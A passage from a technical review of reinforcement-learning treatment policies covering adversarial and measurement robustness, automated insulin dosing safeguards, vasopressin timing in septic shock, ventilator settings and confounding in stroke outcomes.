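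A record can also satisfy every rule but no longer describe the same person. In one of Liu's examples, an attack lowers a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18, and the correction raises it to 22.5. The record now believably describes someone who is not obese, so a lower predicted risk may well be correct. Similarly, a false report of a heart attack ought to raise the predicted risk. In image recognition, by contrast, an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so a new label is plainly an error. Liu counts every reversed prediction as such an error in the success rate, even when the new answers would justify the reversal.

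Most of the reversals were probably false alarms. With a death rate of 4.5%, at most about 5% of correctly classified records can belong to people who died, so a random sample of 1,000 consists almost entirely of survivors rated as low risk. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the more dangerous error of hiding a high risk. A shift in predicted risk from 49% to 51% also counts the same as one from 10% to 90%, though a doctor who saw the percentages would treat the two very differently.

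The attacks target the guesser and hold the mask fixed, and Liu did not measure whether altered answers changed the order of questions. The experiment therefore mainly tests a prediction network and does not examine the risk specific to a sequential policy. It covers one system, which predicts death within four years. Liu calls this task diagnostic, but it is a prognosis.

Liu also assumes that the attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights, and concedes that this is unlikely in practice. This assumption is less of a limitation because Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked policies for games and robots using only the policies' outputs. But anyone who can change a patient's answers could enter a false diagnosis directly.

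### Ordinary errors in a cancer policy

Liu compares changes of 0.1 to 0.3 to minor measurement errors. The sizes may be similar, but an attack shifts every answer in the worst direction, while ordinary errors do so only by chance. A patient who forgets a diagnosis makes one large error in one answer. To estimate how often such errors change a verdict, researchers would need realistic error rates, which they could get by interviewing the same people twice. Similar questions arise for automated insulin systems when glucose sensors are faulty, and for language models when patients' messages are reworded.

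*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies random error in a policy that decides each month whether a man with advanced prostate cancer should take the drug abiraterone. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to the drug and leaves resistant ones to grow without competition, so planned breaks can delay the cancer's return. The policy tracks the tumour through PSA, a protein measured in the blood. An existing rule, AT50, stops the drug when PSA falls below half its starting level and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting level.

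The team tested the policies on 1,000 simulated patients, using both exact PSA readings and readings with random errors of up to about 20%. They counted a patient as harmed if his cancer progressed more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment.

| Treatment rule | Months without progression, exact PSA | With PSA errors | Harmed, exact PSA (%) | Harmed, with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
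| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 | – | – |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy trained on exact PSA | 50.35 | 32.96 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Policy trained with PSA errors | 45.94 | 44.49 | – | 2.0 |

The errors did harm although nobody designed them to. Random changes tend to cancel out when a network reads many inputs at once, but this policy reads only one measurement a month, so a single false reading can cause a month of wrong treatment. A tumour 20% above its starting size, which counts as progression, can give a PSA reading just below the starting level, so treatment restarts too late. AT50 lost nearly all its advantage over continuous treatment in this way, so an interpretable rule, with two thresholds that any doctor can read and follow, can be as fragile as a neural network.

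The simulated errors may have been too large. Xie and colleagues based them on a laboratory figure of about 19%, the smallest difference between two PSA readings that can be distinguished from chance variation. By the usual formula, that figure implies a standard deviation of about 7% in each reading, but the simulated errors had a standard deviation of nearly 12%. The errors were also independent from month to month, so the policy could learn to average them out, but averaging would not correct a test that always reads low.

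### Defences and what they guarantee

Input checks are the simplest protection. Software can reject impossible values, prompt users to check contradictory answers and accept only valid codes. This ensures that a record follows the rules, but not that it is true. A bad rule can also exclude accurate data. For example, Liu's limit of 140 would reject true readings from younger people with high blood pressure if it were used as an input check.

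Adversarial training adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data, paired with the correct outcomes, and regenerates them as the network changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate on images altered this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% to 90%. The prostate policy trained with random PSA errors may therefore have little protection against deliberate ones.

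Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to attacks that its developers have not tried. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that game policies trained this way became more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across an image. Robustness can also reduce performance, as it did by 4.4 months for the prostate policy when PSA was exact. For a questionnaire, the size of the permitted change needs to be chosen with particular care, because training a network to keep its output the same under changes of 2.0 would teach it to ignore the answers.

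Certified bounds provide a mathematical guarantee that holds for all input changes up to a stated size. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review the main methods in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. One of them, CARRL, calculates how low each action's Q-value could fall for any input within the limit, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If a low dose has a Q-value of 61 that could fall to 40, and a high dose has a Q-value of 60 that could not fall below 55, CARRL picks the high dose.

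Another method, CROP, averages the Q-values over many copies of the input with random noise added. It then calculates a radius within which no change to the input can alter the chosen action:

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averaged Q-values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On the ±100 scale used for sepsis, Q-values of 61 and 20 give a radius of 0.30σ, while 61.0 and 60.9 give 0.0009σ. The certified radius is therefore close to zero when the top two Q-values are nearly equal, even if switching actions would be harmless, and it is larger when they are far apart, even if confounded records produced the gap.

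Other methods certify the average total reward over a whole sequence of decisions. Li and colleagues extended these to objectives that penalise variable results. More cautious training raised the guaranteed reward up to a point, then lowered it. Because the guarantee covers an average, individual patients can still fare badly.

All these guarantees depend on a sensible limit for the changes. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) argues against using one limit for every input, because inputs differ in meaning and the same error matters more in some states than in others. It sets separate limits for each input and state, based on how much loss of performance is tolerable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) likewise starts from the lowest acceptable performance and calculates how large the observation errors can become before a policy falls below it. Neither method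 has been tested clinically yet, but a hospital could directly compare the tolerable error from the second method with its laboratory's known precision.

For a short questionnaire, developers could calculate exactly how often wrong answers reverse the verdict, without using these methods. Liu's version asks at most eight questions. If all are yes-or-no, there are eight ways to get one answer wrong and 28 ways to get two wrong. The survey records contain the answers to every question, so developers can run each of these 36 altered interviews to the end, even if the later questions change, and count the reversals. Where a single answer decides the verdict, as a past heart attack reasonably might, the interviewer can ask the patient to confirm it.

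## Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system turns a glucose reading into a dose within minutes, so an error in the reading can affect the dose without a clinician checking it. An interviewer can ask a patient to confirm a surprising answer before anyone acts on it, but an automated insulin system usually has no similar step.

### Sensor, controller and pump

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level about every five minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). Levels above that range mostly do harm over years, but severely low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death within hours.

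*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) reports that the body can take up to six hours to absorb a dose of insulin fully. A controller therefore has to allow for insulin on board, which is insulin that the pump has delivered but that has yet to act. Nobody can remove excess insulin once the pump has delivered it. Stopping the pump takes time to have an effect, and a patient who could eat sugar to counter the overdose may be asleep and not notice the danger.

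Many commercial controllers use a PID formula, which sets the dose based on how far the glucose reading is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The formula responds only once glucose has begun to rise, so users usually have to announce their meals. Researchers hoped that a reinforcement learning policy could recognise a meal from the readings and respond sooner.

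### Training on virtual patients

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients in a version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Each policy set the size of the next insulin dose based on the past four hours of glucose sensor readings and insulin doses. The reward was the negative of a risk score that assigns the same risk to glucose levels of 3.9 and 15.6 mmol/L.

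Because this reward was always negative, a policy could increase its total reward by driving glucose to a lethal level, which ended the simulation early. The team added a penalty of 100,000 for reaching a lethal level.

The table compares the policies with PID control over ten-day test runs. A catastrophic failure is a run in which glucose fell below 0.3 mmol/L.

| Controller | Meals announced | Median time in range (%) | Median time below 3.9 mmol/L (%) | Catastrophic failures (%) |
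|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 71.7 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 72.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| PID | Yes | 76.5 | 3.2 | 0.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 77.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The policies reduced hypoglycaemia but barely changed the time in range. Each policy had also trained for about 6,000 simulated days, or 16 years, by trial and error on the patient it would later treat, which no real patient could provide. Starting from a policy trained on another patient cut the training to 1,000 days.

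The low failure rate depended on which version of a policy the team kept, because performance rose and fell during training. When the team kept the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When it chose the version with the lowest risk on separate validation runs, nearly a fifth of test runs still failed this way. The rate fell to 0.07% only when the team first discarded every version under which glucose had dropped below 1.7 mmol/L in validation.

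Rare failures were also easy to miss. The policies transferred from other patients failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs, but in none of the first 450, which covered more than 12 simulated years. At the overall failure rate, 450 runs would produce one failure on average, but more than a third of the time they would produce none.

### Patients outside the training group

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies trained to be safe on some virtual patients stay safe on others. They used eight algorithms that maximise reward while keeping the expected penalty for unsafe events, calculated only over the training patients, under a set limit. Policies that met the limit in training often exceeded it on unseen patients, whose bodies respond differently to insulin. This happened across types of diabetes, age groups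 and families of algorithms.

The team then added a shield, a separate program that checks doses while the policy is running. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely doses, and the shield penalizes any dose whose forecast falls outside the safe range. For two of the strongest algorithms, the shield raised time in range by 13–14%. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) also uses forecasts to filter the doses chosen by a reinforcement learning controller.

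The shield that Kwon and colleagues built is inactive during much of the descent into hypoglycaemia. Below 3.3 mmol/L, it blocks all insulin and recommends sugar. Between 3.3 and 4.4, it switches off because its forecasts in that range had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. Above 4.4, it makes a risky dose less likely but does not rule it out. The simulator modelled advice about meals and mealtime insulin that a patient could decline, with background insulin fixed, so the results do not directly describe a pump that acts alone.

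### Six false readings

A forecast helps only if it starts from the right glucose level. In a hypothetical case, a patient's glucose is steady at the controller's target of 6.0 mmol/L, and her background insulin is just enough to hold it there. One extra unit of insulin will eventually lower her glucose by 2.0 mmol/L. The sensor then starts to read 3.0 mmol/L too high, and a simple policy adds 0.3 units at each of the next six readings.

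| Minutes | True glucose (mmol/L) | Sensor reading (mmol/L) | Extra insulin so far (units) | Glucose once that insulin has acted (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At 30 minutes the sensor recovers and shows 5.9, which looks normal. But almost all of the extra insulin has not acted yet, and without sugar or a timely cut in background insulin, her glucose will fall to about 2.4. Each dose alone would have lowered it by only 0.6.

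A better policy would subtract insulin on board. Bringing a reading of 9.0 down to 6.0 takes 1.5 units, so this policy would stop after the fifth dose. Her glucose would still fall to 3.0, because a controller that brings the reading to its target leaves the true level 3.0 below that target. Averaging several readings would not help, since they all share the same error.

A jump from 6.0 to 9.0 within five minutes is too fast for real glucose, so a check on the rate of change would catch it. If the same offset built up over two hours, it could look like the normal rise after a meal.

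### What a dose limit can stop

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on each dose. With a limit of 0.5 units, if a software error multiplied a 0.3-unit dose by ten, the pump would deliver 0.5 units instead of 3.0. The limit works regardless of how the controller chose the dose, so nobody has to understand its neural network. But all six doses in the example are below 0.5 units, so the limit would not prevent the accumulated overdose. It also doesn't protect a patient from receiving too little insulin.

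A limit on the total insulin delivered over a period works better here. If the pump could deliver no more than 1.0 extra unit in two hours, the patient's glucose would settle at 4.0. But she might need five units for dinner. A system that works without meal announcements has to allow a dose that large, so a faulty controller could deliver it too. Fox and colleagues set the maximum for each five-minute step at roughly a normal mealtime dose, which on its own would permit twelve such doses in an hour.

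GlucOS, an insulin-delivery app by Venugopalan and colleagues, limits the total in a less arbitrary way. Its main controller uses a neural network, trained without reinforcement learning, to predict meals. A simple PID controller calculates its own dose alongside it. The app adds up the differences between the two doses over the past three hours and reduces the main controller's dose if its total would exceed the PID controller's by more than three hours' worth of background insulin. This is because two correct controllers should deliver about the same total over time and differ mainly in timing. If a predicted meal never comes, the body's own glucose production should use up the early insulin over the next three hours.

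The team tested the limit on 21 virtual patients by multiplying every dose from the neural network by ten. The patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia without the limit, but 78.2% of the time in range with it. When the network dosed correctly, the limit lowered time in range only slightly, from 88.4% to 86.8%. The PID controller alone achieved 82.5%.

Venugopalan and colleagues also wrote machine-checked proofs for the code that delivers insulin. The core algorithms were correct, but the work exposed nine bugs in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings. The proofs assume that sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

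That assumption excludes the invented patient's fault. Her PID controller would receive the same false reading and add insulin too, and the limit restricts only the difference between the two controllers. GlucOS also stops delivery if glucose falls much faster than the insulin on board can explain. A constant offset would probably pass this check too, because it does not change the rate of fall.

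Evidence from people is limited. One person used the full system, and in his first week with the neural network alone making predictions, he spent 97.2% of the time in range and none in hypoglycaemia. The app fell back on the PID controller's commands 27.1% of the time. Six others used only its warnings of approaching hypoglycaemia. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot crossover trial of another neural-network controller, which kept patients in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established algorithm. Patients spent 1.9% of the time below range with the neural network and 1.8% with the established algorithm. The review presents the controller as a way to calculate similar doses with less computation, not as a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

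### Faults injected on purpose

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, tested a separate safety program that tries to correct faults reaching the insulin controller. They used two controllers, the open-source OpenAPS and a standard dosing formula, neither of which used reinforcement learning. In some simulations they temporarily raised or lowered the controller's glucose value by 1.8 or 3.6 mmol/L. In others they froze the value or altered the insulin output. They ran 882 simulations for each of 20 virtual patients, each lasting 12.5 hours without meals. Of the 17,640 simulations, 6,545 led to glucose outside the range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

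KnowSafe, the safety program, uses neural networks trained on simulated data to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. If the forecast glucose leaves the safe range, the program plans a gradual path back, and another network chooses insulin doses to follow that path. Training penalizes the networks for breaking medical rules, such as a rule to stop insulin when glucose is low and falling.

When the team repeated the 6,545 dangerous simulations, KnowSafe prevented the hazard in 92.8% of them, and glucose never fell below 3.0. The medical rules alone prevented 50.9% of the hazards, and glucose still fell below 3.0 in 5.7% of the simulations. The rules can indicate that insulin should be reduced, but not by how much. Similar networks trained without the rules prevented 52.7%. In the 11,095 harmless simulations, KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily 5.4% of the time but caused no new hazards.

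These results depend on where the fault occurs. In the main test, the safety program received the correct sensor reading even when the controller did not. The invented patient's system had no such reading. In another test, the sensor itself was faulty, so a detector checked for implausible readings and KnowSafe estimated the true glucose level from earlier ones. Its success rate fell only to 88.7%, but the share of simulations with hypoglycaemia rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. The training simulations contained the same kinds of faults as the tests, so a new kind could be harder to correct.

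### Trials with doctors in the loop

Hospital insulin systems usually advise a doctor, and their policies can be trained on patient records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained such a policy on data from 5,228 patients. Its average dosing error was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians, but the gap narrowed on outside data, to 1.90 compared with 2.24. A smaller dosing error does not show what patients' glucose would have been under the model's doses. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, have since released 376,310 insulin decisions from intensive care with their original timing. They treat every glucose check as a decision, so the data include times when staff deliberately left the dose unchanged.

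In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used their system, RL-DITR, to treat patients. It learned from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai hospitals. The team first trained a model to predict each patient's glucose. They then used reinforcement learning to train a dosing policy on the model's predictions, and also rewarded the policy for matching clinicians' doses. Rewarding these matches was a sensible precaution, because the model's glucose predictions were off by more than 2 mmol/L on average.

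In the 2022 trial, 16 inpatients received insulin injections for up to five days, based on the policy's recommended doses. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them.

| Outcome | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (%) | 61.4 | 85.5 |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L (%) | 1.2 | 1.3 |

None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, that result is compatible with a true risk as high as one in six. The trial also had no control group, and the patients were eating standard hospital meals under specialist care. When planning the trial's size, the team assumed that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11, the same fall that the trial found. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the outcomes reflect both the policy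 and the doctors' review, and the effects of the rejected doses are unknown.

In a later trial that did have a comparison group, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses guided by a system called iNCDSS or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% interval for the 2.7-point difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0, and its lower end was within the 6-point shortfall that the trial had set as acceptable. Adverse events did not differ significantly, and no one had a severe glucose event.

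This is much better evidence that computer advice can match specialists, but it may not be evidence for reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes iNCDSS as machine-learning-driven, a term that covers many methods besides reinforcement learning. Physicians also reviewed the system's advice, and every patient was on a specialist ward in China, where staff would quickly question an unusual dose.

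## Reported gains in septic shock, ventilation and stroke

Few treatment policies have reached a randomised trial. More often, researchers use external validation: they apply a trained policy to records from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and check whether patients did better when their care happened to match its advice. This is a harder test than using held-back records from the original dataset. Even so, a gain found in external validation can shrink or disappear under a different analysis.

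### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock have blood pressure so low that they need vasopressors. Doctors normally begin with norepinephrine. If that does not raise the pressure enough, guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, but they leave the timing vague. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy to choose when to start vasopressin. Their study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients already on norepinephrine at 232 US hospitals.

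The training data came from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the policy could start vasopressin or wait. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive-care clinicians, the reward function subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each hour of survival. It also added three points for a fall in the SOFA organ-failure score and one each for lower lactate, a recovery of blood pressure to 65 mm Hg and a lower norepinephrine dose.

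The team then applied the policy to 10,217 patients in three outside datasets and compared its advice with what doctors had done.

| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock (hours) | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

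The researchers recorded whether each patient's care matched the advice in every hour. After they adjusted for recorded differences between patients, matching care was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is a smaller effect than 19% fewer deaths. If the ratio applied to a whole stay, it would lower a mortality of 40%, close to the 41% seen in the outside patients, to about 35%.

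### Checking a start time

Each hour, the policy chooses only whether to start vasopressin, and it makes no further choices after starting. Over 72 hours, this allows 73 possible courses, one for each starting hour and one for never starting. A policy that picks among 25 dose combinations every four hours, like the AI Clinician, allows 25¹⁸, or about 10²⁵, in the same period. Far more recorded patients will therefore have received care close to a given start time than close to a given sequence of doses. A doctor can also quickly compare a recommended start time with the actual one, and a trial can assign patients to start earlier or later.

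Among the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the hour the policy recommended.

Although the decision is simple, the policy bases it on more than a dozen measurements. The team ranked these with SHAP, and the four most important were time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Like the AI Clinician's ranking, this one does not explain the advice for a particular patient.

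A policy can overuse a treatment when it has few others to choose from. In work by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy intubated too many patients because intubation was the only treatment it could offer. The OVISS policy could offer only vasopressin, and recommended it for nearly three times as many patients as doctors did. It may have partly learned to recognise patients who needed more care of some kind, not necessarily vasopressin. Retraining it with fluids and norepinephrine doses among its actions would test this.

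### New hospitals and new settings

The association with lower mortality was similar in all three outside datasets, which is good evidence that the policy had not merely learned practices specific to five California hospitals. But the test was narrower than the count of 232 hospitals suggests. The eICU dataset accounts for 208 of those hospitals but only 910 patients, or about four per hospital. About 61% of the outside patients came from one Pennsylvania health system, UPMC.

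The datasets also seem to record care differently. At the onset of shock, 57% of the UPMC patients were on a ventilator, compared with 1% in MIMIC-IV. Patients are unlikely to differ that much between two American hospital systems, so the variable probably means something different in each dataset. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) adds that MIMIC-IV and eICU lack the information needed to identify septic shock reliably by the current definition.

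Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department is a larger change than moving it between intensive care units. The OVISS data from MIMIC-IV and eICU cover only intensive care, so they could not test this change. The UPMC records include some patients who received critical care outside intensive care units, but the published results combine all locations. They therefore don't show whether the policy's advice is reliable in the first hours of emergency care, when few laboratory results are back and the policy has to rely on older values. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says some hospitals require a central line before they give vasopressin, which delays the drug whatever the policy advises.

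### The same patients, analysed differently

OVISS was less robust to changes in the analysis than to changes of hospital. Kalimouttou and colleagues reported that the results were no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every component of the reward equal weight. Using a discount factor of 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20, moved the odds ratio for death to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Adding hospital and ward characteristics to the UPMC analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

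The benefit may still be real, since both intervals include 0.81. But there is no strong medical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps, and a doctor would want evidence for a drug that doesn't depend on that choice.

The reward is especially questionable because vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so the policy could earn points for these immediate effects even if the drug saved nobody. Twenty such points offset the penalty for a death. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which these small gains can never outweigh that penalty. The Bottom Line points out that, if only survival time and death are counted, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because death subtracts 20 points from 44.

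Then there is confounding. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues note that antibiotics were missing as well. A team that starts vasopressin early may also be quick with antibiotics, and Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early use could simply be a sign of closer attention. They measured how strong such a hidden factor would have to be with an E-value, calculated from a risk ratio RR above 1:

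E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio. For an odds ratio of 0.81, that gives 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, so E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. A hidden factor linked to both matching care and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole association. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no effect. Prompt, appropriate antibiotics might well be that important in septic shock.

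One point in the policy's favour is that doctors gave vasopressin mainly to their sickest patients, so any unrecorded severity should have made early treatment look worse than it was.

### Better than doctors, or only earlier?

According to CHEST Physician, Achamallah mainly objects that OVISS gives no evidence that an algorithm makes these choices better than doctors do. She reads it as showing that patients do better when vasopressin starts early and at lower norepinephrine doses, which guidelines already encourage. If she is right, a hospital could get the benefit without an algorithm by following the guidelines more closely.

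A comparison with a sensible simple rule would help decide between these readings. The team did compare the policy with three simple rules, which started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure was still below 65 mm Hg twelve hours after onset. All three were associated with higher mortality than doctors' care. But Murray and colleagues point out that these rules start the drug much later than current guidance suggests. They propose thresholds of 2 mmol/L for lactate, 0.25 µg/kg/min for norepinephrine, and six hours for persistent low blood pressure. The learned policy might have no advantage over rules with these thresholds.

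Achamallah's conclusion also needs some caution. In one of the OVISS checks, a fixed start two hours after onset was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Other observational evidence is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes a study in which starting within six hours was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.69, while SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* cites another analysis of public databases as evidence that severity of shock affects outcomes more than any time limit does. Murray and colleagues cite pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). OVISS suggests a larger benefit, although those trials did not compare start times.

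*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial in Utah and Idaho that directly tests when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals switch between two strategies in random order. Under one, doctors add vasopressin once the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and under the other they wait until 0.4. The median doses in OVISS, 0.20 for the policy and 0.37 for clinicians, fall between these thresholds. The trial can show whether starting early saves lives, but testing whether an algorithm picks the moment better than a fixed threshold would require a third group.

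### Ventilator settings

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions published VentPilot, which combines offline reinforcement learning with the preferences of intensive-care doctors to recommend ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the evidence. The study included 4,296 adults, with data from 3,002 of them used for development.

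Among 283 patients held out for testing in Seoul, those whose care was closer to the advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days. Among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic, the difference was 3.1 days. Ventilator-free days are days on which a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually counted over four weeks. Either difference would be a substantial benefit if the settings had caused it.

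Nobody assigned these patients to VentPilot's settings, however, so severity of illness can distort the comparison, as it can with the AI Clinician's mortality curves. When a patient's lungs recover quickly, doctors can keep to standard settings, which the policy would also recommend. When the lungs keep getting worse, doctors may try one unusual setting after another. The first patient's treatment will match the policy's advice more closely, and that patient will have more ventilator-free days, even if the settings made no difference. Lee and colleagues weighted their comparison to allow for recorded differences between patients, but as Nonalgorithmic points out, a doctor may have changed a setting because of something the database captured poorly.

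The drop from 5.0 to 3.1 days could mean that the policy fits Seoul's patients better, or it could be chance, since the larger figure comes from the smaller group. VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation, but that score is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the difference in days.

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) estimated the return of VentAI, an earlier ventilation policy, at 83.3 in the first database and 84.1 in the second, against 51.1 for physicians. The close agreement between databases makes it unlikely that VentAI had only memorised the first, but it is not evidence against a bias common to both. Doctors everywhere change the settings of patients who are deteriorating, so a comparison that misses part of the deterioration will be wrong in much the same way at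 every hospital.

### A gain that disappeared in stroke

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, investigated how such a bias could produce a convincing result. The study used data from 44,894 patients treated at 20 large South Korean hospitals for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. After a stroke, doctors prescribe drugs to prevent further clots. Rhee's policy chose among six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

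The basic reward used the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. It subtracted one-sixth of the patient's score three months after the stroke, applied an extra penalty for death, and added a small bonus for a very good recovery. Some versions also subtracted 0.2 if the patient deteriorated markedly within the first 72 hours. Rhee then repeated the work with rewards that excluded the part of each outcome that a separate model could predict from the patient's condition on arrival. The gains are differences between the policy and the doctors, estimated by fitted Q-evaluation.

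| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Disability and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, with predicted part removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, with predicted parts removed | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

Taken alone, the second row shows a highly statistically significant but very small improvement. A full point on the mRS is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. The p-value also exaggerates the evidence, because it was calculated as if 15 overlapping splits of the same patients were independent.

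Rhee calls the cause reward-embedded confounding, meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as the effect of treatment. In an invented example, drugs A and B work equally well. Of 100 patients with mild strokes, 80 get A and 20 get B, and all end with an mRS of 1. Of 100 with severe strokes, 20 get A and 80 get B, and all end with an mRS of 4. Patients on A average 1.6 and patients on B average 3.4. A model that does not fully separate mild from severe strokes will attribute some of that difference to the drugs. At worst, it will predict that giving everyone A would improve the average from 2.5 to 1.6, when the switch would not change outcomes at all.

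Subtracting the outcome expected from each patient's condition on arrival, 1 for the mild strokes and 4 for the severe ones, leaves zero for every patient, whichever drug they took, so the gain disappears.

The example also shows when the subtraction matters. A model that compared A with B separately among mild and severe patients would have found no gain in the first place. The same holds in general. Let f(x₀) be the predicted mRS of a patient with data x₀ on arrival. For any fixed policy π, adding f(x₀)/6 to the final reward changes its value by an amount that does not depend on the treatment:

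V_new(π) = V(π) + γ E[f(x₀)] / 6

The extra term is identical for the policy and for the doctors, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The theorem that Xu and colleagues use involves the same cancellation. The algebra holds for any function of the data on arrival, although Rhee argues that such guarantees fail when the reward includes a confounded pathway. With exact estimates, the extra term would not have changed the gain of a given policy.

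The estimates did change, so something in them was wrong. One likely reason is that the fitted model had not fully adjusted for severity. The separate prediction model used 743 features of the patient on arrival, while the policy's state contained 421, so the subtraction could add information about prognosis that the value estimate had lacked. Part of the change may also have come from dropping the death penalty and the recovery bonus from the adjusted reward, since a policy trained on a new reward can learn different choices. Reward-embedded confounding is then best understood as ordinary confounding by severity that the value model did not remove, and Rhee's subtraction is a useful way to expose it.

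### How firm is the null result?

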